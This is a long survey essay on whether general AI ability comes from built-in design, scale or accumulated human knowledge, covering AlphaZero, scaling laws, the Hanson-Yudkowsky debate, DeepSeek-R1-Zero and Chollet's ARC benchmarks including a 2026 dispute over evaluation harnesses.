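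AlphaZero answered the question in chess, which was the right game for the test. Silver and colleagues confirmed that earlier chess programs using Monte Carlo search had been much weaker than conventional ones. They attribute AlphaZero's success to the way its search handles the neural network's errors, which are sometimes large. A conventional chess search assumes best play by both sides, so one bad misjudgement can determine the choice of move. Monte Carlo search averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel out. Langford's premise was sound, but AlphaZero's search no longer depended on the random games that had suited Go.

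His other criticism has held up better. The Atari player had done poorly on about a quarter of the games, and he suspected that it explored only by making small random changes to its existing behavior, so it could not find rewards many steps away. MuZero's median score does not show that this problem was solved, because a median is unaffected by how badly a player does in its worst games.

### What DeepMind still built in

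DeepMind's main paper on AlphaGo Zero, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), described the system's learning as *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. Marcus (2018) called this overstated in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. He treated any thinking system as a product of its built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience.

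DeepMind's Go programs had much more built in. Programmers supplied the tree search, the rules, the structure of the board and, through convolution, the assumption that a pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on it. The old Atari player had neither the rules nor the search, and Marcus inferred that it could not have mastered Go. He suspected that DeepMind had tried this and failed without reporting it, though he had no evidence. He concluded that AlphaGo's success illustrated "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

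He also listed things a human player could do that these programs could not, such as play on a board of another size, lose on purpose, say whether a position is symmetrical, or learn the rules of a new game. He thought the results were evidence of success only at games like Go, where both players can see the full state of the game, chance plays no part, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

This correctly describes the programs of 2017, and the point about separate networks also held for MuZero. His forecasts were less accurate. He wrote that DeepMind was unlikely to match its success if it removed more of the human knowledge, and called this indisputable. MuZero worked without the built-in rules and performed no worse. He also expected that a system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than a system for only one of them. MuZero handled both using the search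 method from the board-game programs, with less built-in knowledge of the board games than AlphaZero had.

Tree search remained at every step, so Marcus was right that DeepMind never succeeded at Go without it. This is consistent with Sutton's argument, because search is one of the two things he says researchers should build in. He and Marcus disagree about more specific knowledge. Marcus's ten candidates for building in included objects, causality and places, while Sutton named objects and space among the things to leave out. The game programs cannot settle this disagreement because none of them had to understand an ordinary scene.

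The self-play systems also had a great advantage over any system in the outside world. The Berkeley researcher Chelsea Finn told Quanta Magazine that all of their successes came in settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. MuZero only partly removes this restriction, because it learned its model by playing. For its main Atari result it saw 20 billion frames of each game, or more than ten years of continuous play. The magazine's reporter added that games come with a clear goal, while a self-driving car has to weigh speed, law and safety against each other.

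### The scaling hypothesis

Training on text does not require a simulator, and people have already written a vast amount of it. In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a network with 175 billion weights trained to predict the next piece of text. It could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Later that year the pseudonymous writer Gwern used GPT-3 to argue for an old idea in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. On this view, intelligence is just simple units and learning procedures applied to varied experience, at a scale that nobody had yet reached.

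Gwern expects a network trained to predict text to develop broad abilities. For example, the internet contains a huge number of sums. A small network, or one with little training data, does best by memorising some of them. As the data grow, memorising takes up more and more of the network's capacity and still fails on sums it has not seen. Past some point, the most efficient way to predict the answers is to do the arithmetic. The same reasoning applies to every other regularity in the text. If this is right, one training task makes a network learn many skills without anyone having to build them in.

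According to Gwern, training GPT-3 took roughly twice the computing estimated for AlphaGo Zero, which learned one board game. GPT-3's abilities were far broader, and most of that gain must have come from changing the task from playing Go to predicting text.

He offered his explanation of why large networks generalise as a suggestion, and called the question heavily debated. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptic on the forum LessWrong accepted that bigger models would be useful but predicted they would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or really GPT-2, was not.

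### The scaling laws

Much of the confidence came from measurements at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks of many sizes, the largest about two million times the smallest, and recorded the loss of each. Loss measures how badly a network predicts text it has not seen, with zero meaning perfect prediction. It is calculated by taking minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, then averaging over the text.

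With enough data, the loss L depended on the number of weights N in a simple way:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

For 100 million weights this gives a loss of about 2.83, and for a billion weights about 2.38. The tenfold increase cuts the loss by 16%, since 10^−0.076 is about 0.84. The typical probability the network gives the correct next token rises from about 6% to 9%. Each further tenfold increase cuts the loss by another 16%, so halving it takes a network about 9,000 times as large. This pattern was very regular across the whole range.

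One result bears on Marcus's complaint that networks break down away from their training examples. Kaplan and colleagues trained their networks on web pages linked from Reddit, then also tested them on books, Wikipedia and other web text. Loss on the unfamiliar text was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in step with loss on familiar text, so larger networks did better on both. The unfamiliar texts were all ordinary kinds of writing, much closer to the training data than the odd numbers were in Marcus's experiment.

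### What a falling loss predicts

Loss is an average over all tokens, and a particular skill may affect very few of them. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A network that learns to do sums perfectly might cut its loss on those tokens from 5 to 0, but its average loss would fall by only 0.0005, too little to notice in a figure of 2.38. The law can therefore predict the average loss closely without predicting when a network will learn arithmetic.

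Gwern asked how anybody could predict which abilities would emerge when, and admitted he had no answer. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an online analysis, takes the published scores of eight models of different sizes on each benchmark and extends those trends directly, because the scores cannot be derived from the loss laws. This method works only for abilities that somebody has tested and that small models already show to some degree.

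The law also cannot hold forever, because text is never fully predictable, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must eventually flatten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, adds a minimum loss to the formula and treats the formula as a local fit to data, with a slope that depends on the conditions.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the network about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. This encouraged very large models such as GPT-3, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that network size and text should instead grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each. Their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on far more text, outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-weight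 Gopher using the same computing power for training. The results still supported the idea that scale improves prediction, but they made good text a scarcer resource than the 2020 advice had implied.

### Are language models a case of the bitter lesson?

Sutton disagreed with the many people who took the success of language models as the clearest proof yet of his essay. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that language models use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. They learn to imitate what people have written, and the supply of that runs out. He expected that systems that learn from their own experience, with goals and with consequences that correct them, would eventually overtake language models, which would be another instance of the essay's lesson.

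Patel replied in an essay soon afterwards that imitation and learning from experience work together. Developers had used reinforcement learning to bring language models to the gold-medal standard at the mathematics Olympiad, and he argued that nobody could have done this starting from random weights instead of a model trained on human text. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Sutton that language models do not learn purely from experience. But he thought animals do not either, since a newborn zebra can run within minutes and evolution must have supplied most of that ability. Marcus had made the same argument in 2018, using the example of a baby ibex on a cliff.

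In his 2019 essay, Sutton warned against writing human knowledge into programs by hand. He counted speech recognition as a success for learning, although those systems learned from recordings of people, and language models meet the same standard. In 2025 he raised a different objection, that a system that learns from people may get stuck near their level. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence for this, because it became far stronger than its predecessor without training on human games. But AlphaGo Zero could always determine from the rules whether it had won. Mathematical proofs and computer programs allow similar checks, but most of what people write does not.

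## Whether generality comes from architecture or accumulated knowledge

Sutton and Marcus disagreed about how much knowledge designers should write into a system. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already argued over the wider question of whether a machine would become broadly capable because of a good design or because it knew a great deal. They debated on a blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects their exchanges (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden jump in one AI's abilities that leaves the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought a single small team might set it off. That is plausible only if a few good ideas are enough to make a machine broadly capable, so they spent much of the debate on that question.

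Hanson distinguished architecture from content. Architecture is the basic design of a system, including how it learns. Content is what the system knows: facts, routines, strategies and habits.

### Hanson's case for content

Hanson compared a mind to a city. People pay a great deal for land in New York because so many other people and firms are already there. A planner could lay out a better city in the desert, but hardly anyone would move to it. Hanson thought a well-designed mind with little knowledge would be at the same disadvantage.

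Hanson's example from the history of technology was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, and he understood earlier than almost anyone what those tools would look like. But the team never became radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these come from a large community of builders and users.

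In AI, Hanson pointed to Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's staff wrote everyday knowledge into a computer by hand as logical statements. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that modified some of its own rules and that Yudkowsky admired. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that programs learn slowly because they know so little, so people would have to supply knowledge by hand until a program had enough to read and learn by itself. Hanson found this reasonable. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought.

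### Yudkowsky's case for architecture

Yudkowsky thought almost all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play exactly the same chess. Cyc might still be able to count, but its statements about the world would be connected to nothing. Hanson answered that people would also be unable to converse if someone replaced every word they heard or spoke, so the test was a bad one for a system meant to answer questions.

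Yudkowsky's main evidence was a comparison of humans and chimpanzees. Chimps share about 95% of human DNA and have almost the same brain areas, but they don't do science. The two lines separated about five million years ago, which he considered too recent for evolution to have added much complex machinery. He inferred that a small difference in design makes an enormous difference in ability, and that people overlook this because everyone they deal with has the same design. He guessed that about ten more major insights would be enough to build a mind.

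Hanson explained the same facts by culture. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary written after the 2011 debate, he argued that language let people pass on what they had learned, and that this brought only small benefits until enough knowledge had accumulated, after which most of the gains came from that knowledge. He thought that a few people with better brains, isolated in a forest, would still lose to ordinary people with a civilisation behind them.

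Hanson was less convincing on why chimps have no place in human society. He said this was because they refuse to take orders. When Yudkowsky asked whether a tame chimp would make a good scientist, Hanson replied that laboratories have many jobs that need little intelligence, which does not answer the question. Still, both were reasoning from a single case, and both accepted that something changed in humans and that a great deal of knowledge followed. They disagreed about how many more such changes remained to be found.

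Hanson and Yudkowsky were also closer than the contrast between architecture and knowledge suggests, because both expected AI to need human knowledge. Hanson said that machines would somehow have to inherit what is in people's heads. Yudkowsky imagined a team that finds the key insights and builds an AI, which then takes in large amounts of information from the internet. He expected a good enough design to absorb that knowledge quickly, without people preparing it first.

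### The 2017 exchange about AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) claimed DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. People had developed standard sequences of moves and tactics for Go over centuries, and experts taught children the game from an early age. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge of this kind was supposed to protect the world against rapid gains by machines. AlphaGo Zero used none of this knowledge, learning only by playing against itself, and played better than the earlier versions.

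He also argued that if AI companies depended on components from many other companies, as Hanson expected, no laboratory should have been able to pull far ahead, but DeepMind had done so with a simpler program than its previous one. He added that the gains had been very fast. Within about two years, computer Go had gone from programs that could not come close to beating a professional to one so strong that its makers were hardly bothering any more.

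Yudkowsky expected the objection that Go is a closed game in which a program can practise against itself. He answered that human players also have everything they need to learn the game, and they still took centuries to learn it. He conceded that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that he had lost money betting against its progress.

Hanson replied that he had never denied the existence of simple, general tools. Computer science already had many. Programs sort lists far better than people can, and linear regression, a basic way to fit a trend to data, makes better predictions than people do. These tools each work on a wide range of problems, but together they had not brought machines anywhere near human breadth. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. Finding another was little evidence about whether simple tools would ever be enough, because most software solves its problem with complicated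 combinations of them. He wanted to judge by the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad. The human brain was arguably one, and artificial ones would supply more evidence once they existed.

Hanson was right that a single-task program is poor evidence about breadth, for the reasons Bundy and Etzioni had given. But as a commenter on his reply noticed, his count of tools missed that DeepMind had improved its program by removing complicated parts. Someone who thinks strength comes from accumulated detail would not expect that.

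The best objection to Yudkowsky came from an anonymous commenter on his post, who argued that the board and the rules contain everything a Go player needs, but someone who has never been to China knows about it only from what others have said and written. A general AI would be in the same position, so most of its knowledge would have to come from people.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed Hanson in September 2019, eight months before OpenAI published GPT-3 (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*). He still thought that intelligence consists mainly of many tools, none of them fully general. He said he could change his mind if he saw evidence of large single innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance, or of important differences in architecture between the brains of humans and other primates.

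### The score after language models

GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its main mechanism, attention, lets the calculation for each token draw directly on any earlier token in the text. Older recurrent networks read one token at a time and have to carry what they will need later in a running summary. Developers have since used transformers for images, speech and much else with fairly small changes.

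The breadth of GPT-2 and GPT-3 supports Yudkowsky's view. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the 2017 post about three years later, thought much of it also applied to these models. A simple, off-the-shelf design with a great deal of computing power had beaten many specialised programs and improved substantially when OpenAI made it bigger. Nobody had joined hundreds of separate tools together to get this breadth.

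But a transformer with random weights can do nothing useful. GPT-3 acquired its abilities by training on a vast amount of human writing, which took a very large amount of computation. In 2011, Hanson predicted that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", which describes language models better than anything Yudkowsky said in the debate. But Hanson was wrong about how AI systems would acquire that content. Cyc's staff wrote statements by hand for decades, while the developers of language models collected text that people had written for other reasons and trained networks on it.

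Hanson's own test was the complexity of broad systems, and its result depends on whether the trained weights count. The program that defines and trains a transformer is short, so if complexity means only the part engineers have to design, language models are simple and Yudkowsky's prediction was better. If the weights count, language models are complex and Hanson's was better, because a trained network has billions of weights and nobody can summarise what they hold. Hanson did say that complex detail would matter more than architecture.

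### The 2023 review of both records

In 2023 a member of LessWrong went through the debate looking for predictions that later events could check. The table gives the reviewer's verdicts.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI programs arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Probably | Slightly more likely the reverse | Yudkowsky, by a little |
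| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one system help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Which matters more, algorithms or computing power? | Algorithms, by far | Computing power counts for much more than Yudkowsky thought | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Much of it is dispensable | Yes | Unclear, perhaps slightly Hanson |
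| Will a few insights be enough? | Yes, about ten | No, many small ones | Depends on the reading |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better" overall, but accepted that other weightings could produce anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

Yudkowsky had since claimed that GPT-3 confirmed his side, because Hanson expected separate training for separate domains. The reviewer searched the book for a clear prediction that simple architectures would generalise widely and did not find one. The book does contain the claim that an AI with human-like ability in one demanding field would have to be able to learn many others, but that claim is about breadth, not how simple the design would be.

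Several commenters disagreed. One thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning could not work, since he had admired Cyc for building in many skills by hand. If so, the success of language models counts against him much more than losing one point about Cyc. Another would have judged Hanson the clear winner on the question about human knowledge, because the most useful systems rely so heavily on imitating people, with game-playing systems the exception.

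Commenters also disputed the verdict on sharing. The reviewer pointed out that developers adapt language models to handle images and can sometimes combine two networks just by averaging their weights. Critics replied that averaging usually requires networks that started from the same weights and shared the early part of their training, and that most developers still train each new model from the beginning. Hanson's case would be stronger if two independently trained language models could exchange knowledge directly, but the commenters disagreed about whether that was feasible.

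The reviewer quoted Yudkowsky's rough estimate that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps even one from 1996. A reader answered that researchers in 2008 might eventually have invented transformers if somebody had sent them modern chips, but might have got further with the papers instead. Another reader argued that finding a model's weights takes a lot of computing power but using them takes little, since a language model can run on a laptop. The reviewer replied that the models that fit on a laptop were much worse than the best ones and could not be trained there.

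Yudkowsky's estimate was wrong as a forecast of how people would build broad systems, but it is hard to refute as a claim about the best possible design, which is what he meant. He later blamed the huge amounts of computing on researchers' limitations and denied that they reflected a basic fact about computer science. The final tally deserves little weight because there has been so much argument over the scores, and a prediction that two careful readers score differently was not very precise.

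### Changing the data and keeping the design

Experiments can separate architecture from accumulated knowledge better than history can, because researchers can change one and hold the other fixed. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) did this for in-context learning in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. In-context learning is GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from examples in its prompt, which OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do.

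The experiment used images instead of text. Each training sequence contained eight pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a numeric label, and then one more picture whose label the network had to predict. The pictures came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed either by storing the labels in its weights or by finding the same character earlier in the sequence and copying its label.

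Researchers tested in-context learning by showing the network four examples each of two characters it had never seen, labelled 0 and 1 at random, and asking it to label another example. Guessing would be right half the time. They tested memory by asking about familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence, where a guess is right about once in 1,600 tries.

They then changed the training data. In "bursty" sequences, the character the model had to label appeared three times among the first eight, much as an unusual name appears several times in one news story and then not again for months. With more bursty sequences, the transformer got better at learning from context and worse at remembering labels. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning appeared only when the data had both properties.

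Language models can do both things, so the researchers looked for data that would allow this. They made some characters much more common than others, following the rule

p ∝ 1 / r^α

where r is a character's rank, with 1 for the most common, and p is how often it appears. If α is 0, all characters are equally common, and the network learned only from context. A large α made it memorise the common characters and stop learning from context. At α = 1, where the top character appears twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth, it did both well. Words in natural languages follow roughly the same pattern, although Chan and colleagues cautioned that the best value might differ in other training set-ups.

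These results don't fit neatly with either side of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Training on data with a statistical pattern that rewarded looking back at the examples produced a new way of learning, an ability Yudkowsky would have expected to come from the architecture. But the data did not supply knowledge in Hanson's sense, since the test characters and their labels were new.

### Changing the design and keeping the data

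Chan and colleagues also trained two recurrent networks on the same sequences: a plain one and an LSTM, which is designed to remember things for longer. Both had as many layers and weights as the transformer. The researchers tried many training settings, but neither network ever did better than chance on the in-context test. The transformer was also better at remembering labels, so the recurrent networks had not simply learned to memorize instead of using context. Since a transformer trained on the wrong data failed too, the researchers concluded that "architecture and data are both key".

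Xie (2022), in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, got a different result with artificial text generated by a mixture of simple random processes. A network could do well by working out which process had produced the examples it was given, and both transformers and LSTMs learned in context on this data. The LSTM's failure in the other experiment therefore depended at least partly on the task. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* reports the same effects of burstiness, many rare classes and skew in a minimal network made only of attention layers, which suggests that these effects do not depend on the rest of the transformer.

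All of these networks were tiny compared with GPT-3, and the tests concerned one ability. The results give good reason to doubt that the data alone or the design alone explains that ability. They can't show how much worse a recurrent network trained on the same text with the same computing power would be at the full range of tasks.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the value of human examples

The closest counterpart to AlphaGo Zero among language models is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in January 2025. Developers usually follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. R1-Zero skipped this stage and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

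For each question, the model wrote a group of answers, and the training program adjusted the weights to make the better-scoring ones more likely. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a program scored the answers by fixed rules, checking whether the answer matched the correct one or the code ran properly, and whether the reasoning was in the required format. Nobody supplied worked examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps the answers became longer and more accurate, with a marked jump at about step 8,200, and the model began to stop, reconsider and check its own work.

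This repeats part of Yudkowsky's argument about Go. R1-Zero learned to reason well without first seeing how people reason through problems, a stage developers had assumed was necessary. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied the same method to a range of other models and found significant gains in accuracy. It also found that starting from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning on human examples could limit the development of advanced reasoning.

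The "Zero" in R1-Zero is misleading, however. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights, R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model already pretrained on text. The model could already read a problem, write code and do some mathematics before reinforcement learning began. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) attributes the result to pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, and notes that the source of the practice questions is unknown. R1-Zero is closer to the original AlphaGo, which first imitated human players and then improved by playing against itself. The results in *SimpleRL-Zoo* fit this reading, because a model's initial abilities were among the factors that shaped the reasoning it developed.

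DeepSeek also went back to human examples for the model it meant people to use. R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), so the company built R1 by alternating supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the first batch of examples at only a few thousand. It also describes reinforcement learning without them as unstable, with repetitive loops. That seems too strong as a general rule, since R1-Zero kept improving throughout its training and the recipe worked on other models. In any case, a few thousand examples add very little to the text the base model had already absorbed.

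### What would settle it

A commenter on Hanson's 2017 reply said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would move them strongly towards Yudkowsky's view. Language models may provide such a record, but people would first have to agree on whether the weights count as complexity. Otherwise, each side could cite the same record as evidence for its own view.

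A direct experiment would keep the architecture and computing power fixed while replacing more and more of the human writing in training with the network's own practice. If the network stayed broadly capable with almost no human writing, accumulated knowledge would matter far less than Hanson thought. If it lost that breadth despite plenty of practice, Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo Zero would not extend beyond games and other problems with checkable answers. R1-Zero is not such a test, because DeepSeek removed the worked examples but kept the pretraining on human text.

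The opposite experiment would change the design and keep the text and computing power fixed, as Chan and colleagues did, but it would use networks the size of a modern language model and test them across many subjects. If recurrent networks and other old designs came close to transformers, architecture would be a matter of efficiency. If a wide gap remained even with more text and computing power, the transformer would be the kind of large, single innovation that Hanson told AI Impacts could change his mind.

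## The argument that many skills do not add up to general intelligence

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how a machine would come to have broad abilities, but other researchers doubt that broad abilities amount to general intelligence. Suppose one network can translate, write code and play a hundred games. Its developers may have trained it on each of these tasks, and it may fail at a game it wasn't trained on. On this view, a system with a thousand skills differs from AlphaGo only in how many things people trained it to do.

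In 2016, critics could make this argument by naming something AlphaGo could not do, such as driving. That is much harder with a general model, so anyone making the argument now needs a test that does more than count skills. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the best-known attempt in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

### Chollet's definition

Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". This is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and practice, on tasks different enough from the practice that it can't rely on memory alone.

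Suppose Mira and Tom have never played cards, and both learn the same new game. A month later, each wins half their games against a club player, Mira after 20 practice games and Tom after 2,000. They get the same score on a test of skill, but Mira is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, at least for games like this one. If she had spent years on a very similar game, learning this one in 20 games would be much weaker evidence of intelligence. And if the club player kept dealing hands that Tom had already seen, Tom could win by remembering what to play.

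Leaving out some weighting and averaging, Chollet's formula for one task is

intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the test situations are unlike the practice. If Mira and Tom both started with prior knowledge worth 10 games, her score under the formula is 67 times his (2,010 ÷ 30). Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of computer programs, and nobody can calculate them exactly for a real system. He meant the formula as a guide to designing tests and said that other definitions could be equally valid.

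His main worry was that developers can "buy" any level of skill, either by writing knowledge of the task into the program, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by adding training data. He described a simple program that stores a huge number of situations with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, but it would still be useless at any other task and in any situation unlike the stored ones.

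Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked much like that program. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of play in the game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, ordinary players took only days to find strategies that reliably won.

Chollet agreed with Brooks that a machine's skill at one task is poor evidence of wider ability. He added that the general ability behind a chess program belongs to the engineers who wrote it.

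Researchers had already begun to test single systems on collections of Atari games or language exercises. Chollet did not think this solved the problem, because developers knew all the tasks in advance and could prepare for each one. He wanted tasks that were new to both the system and its developers.

Some readers thought the definition left out too much. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 discussion written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Under the definition, a quick novice counts as more intelligent than a slow learner with thirty years of expertise, though most people would rather take a hard problem to the expert.

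### The three versions of the ARC test

Chollet published the definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the missing second grid for a new example. The first grids might contain green loops, and the second grids the same loops with their insides coloured yellow. A person sees that the rule is to fill the loops and applies it to loops of other shapes and sizes.

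The puzzles use no language and no learned symbols. They assume only what some developmental psychologists think people are born with, such as the idea that objects hold together, a sense of small numbers and some basic geometry. This keeps prior knowledge roughly equal between people and machines. Each puzzle has its own rule and comes with only a few examples, so there is little to practise on.

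ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format as the first version but harder rules, often with several steps. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that a person needs about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and their competitions.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Players get no explanation of the controls, the rules or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures, and named each game with a four-character code so that the name gives no clues.

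A player's score depends on how many actions each level takes compared with a human baseline. For a completed level it is

(human actions / player's actions)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets a quarter of the credit for that level, and later levels count for more. This is close to Chollet's definition, because each action is a piece of experience. The formula ignores everything the model learned before it started playing, however.

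The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that some untrained people solved each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it could go into the test if at least two of them finished it, so a typical person might well fail several.

### Results from 2020 to 2026

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winner of the first public contest | about 20% |
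| ARC-AGI-1 | Late 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | about 95% (OpenAI's figure) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
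| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

The first version remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of handwritten operations, and scores stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests. Language models grew enormously over the same period. The foundation reported that even in March 2026, the newest models did badly on these puzzles if they answered straight away.

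The improvement came with reasoning models such as o3, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Chollet called o3's result a "genuine breakthrough". *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that o3 was still not a general intelligence and proposed a broader test.

That history supports part of each side's case. Chollet was right that training a larger network on more text would not be enough to solve his puzzles. But the systems that did solve them were still language models, with additional training and more computing time for each answer.

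The foundation suspects that some of the later scores on the first two versions also came from training on large numbers of similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent millions of puzzles of the same kind, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The private test puzzles are then no longer very new to the model. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but it does not show how much of the score depended on them.

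The results on ARC-AGI-2 also varied with the kind of system. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified a score of 54% for a system that used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers repeatedly, well ahead of Opus 4.5 by itself. The winner of that year's competition, which limited entrants' computing power, reached 24%. Nine months later, OpenAI reported about 95% for GPT-6 Astra in the model's launch announcement.

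### The harness dispute

A language model does not by itself remember earlier requests, so in a long game other software has to send it a record of what has happened. Researchers call this software, which supplies the model's memory, tools and instructions, a harness.

At first, the foundation wanted almost no harness in its official results, because a person who knows the games can write a strategy into the harness, and the score then measures that person's ingenuity. To check this, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the others. On a version of one game, the Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, the score was 0.0% with or without the harness.

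OpenAI objected to the official set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July. The Decoder reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI turned on one setting that kept the reasoning and another that summarised the older parts of the game instead of dropping them. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison requires the same set-up for every company, without special settings.

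In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the "Standard" harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the "Provider Adapter" harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

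The 99.9% score circulated widely alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised this comparison and admitted that the site's own launch coverage had made it. The article also pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness with reasoning at maximum.

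The Next Web was right about the comparison, but its headline overstates the result. The adapter gives Astra back its own earlier thoughts, which a human player remembers without trying, and adds no information about the games. OpenAI's similar settings only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and three times 7.8% is still far below 99.9%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the model. On the standard harness, the fair basis for comparing the two, Astra scored eight times as high as its predecessor.

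With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline was the median among people who had completed the level, so it excluded those who gave up. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledged that this had not happened.

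Astra was less cost-efficient than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

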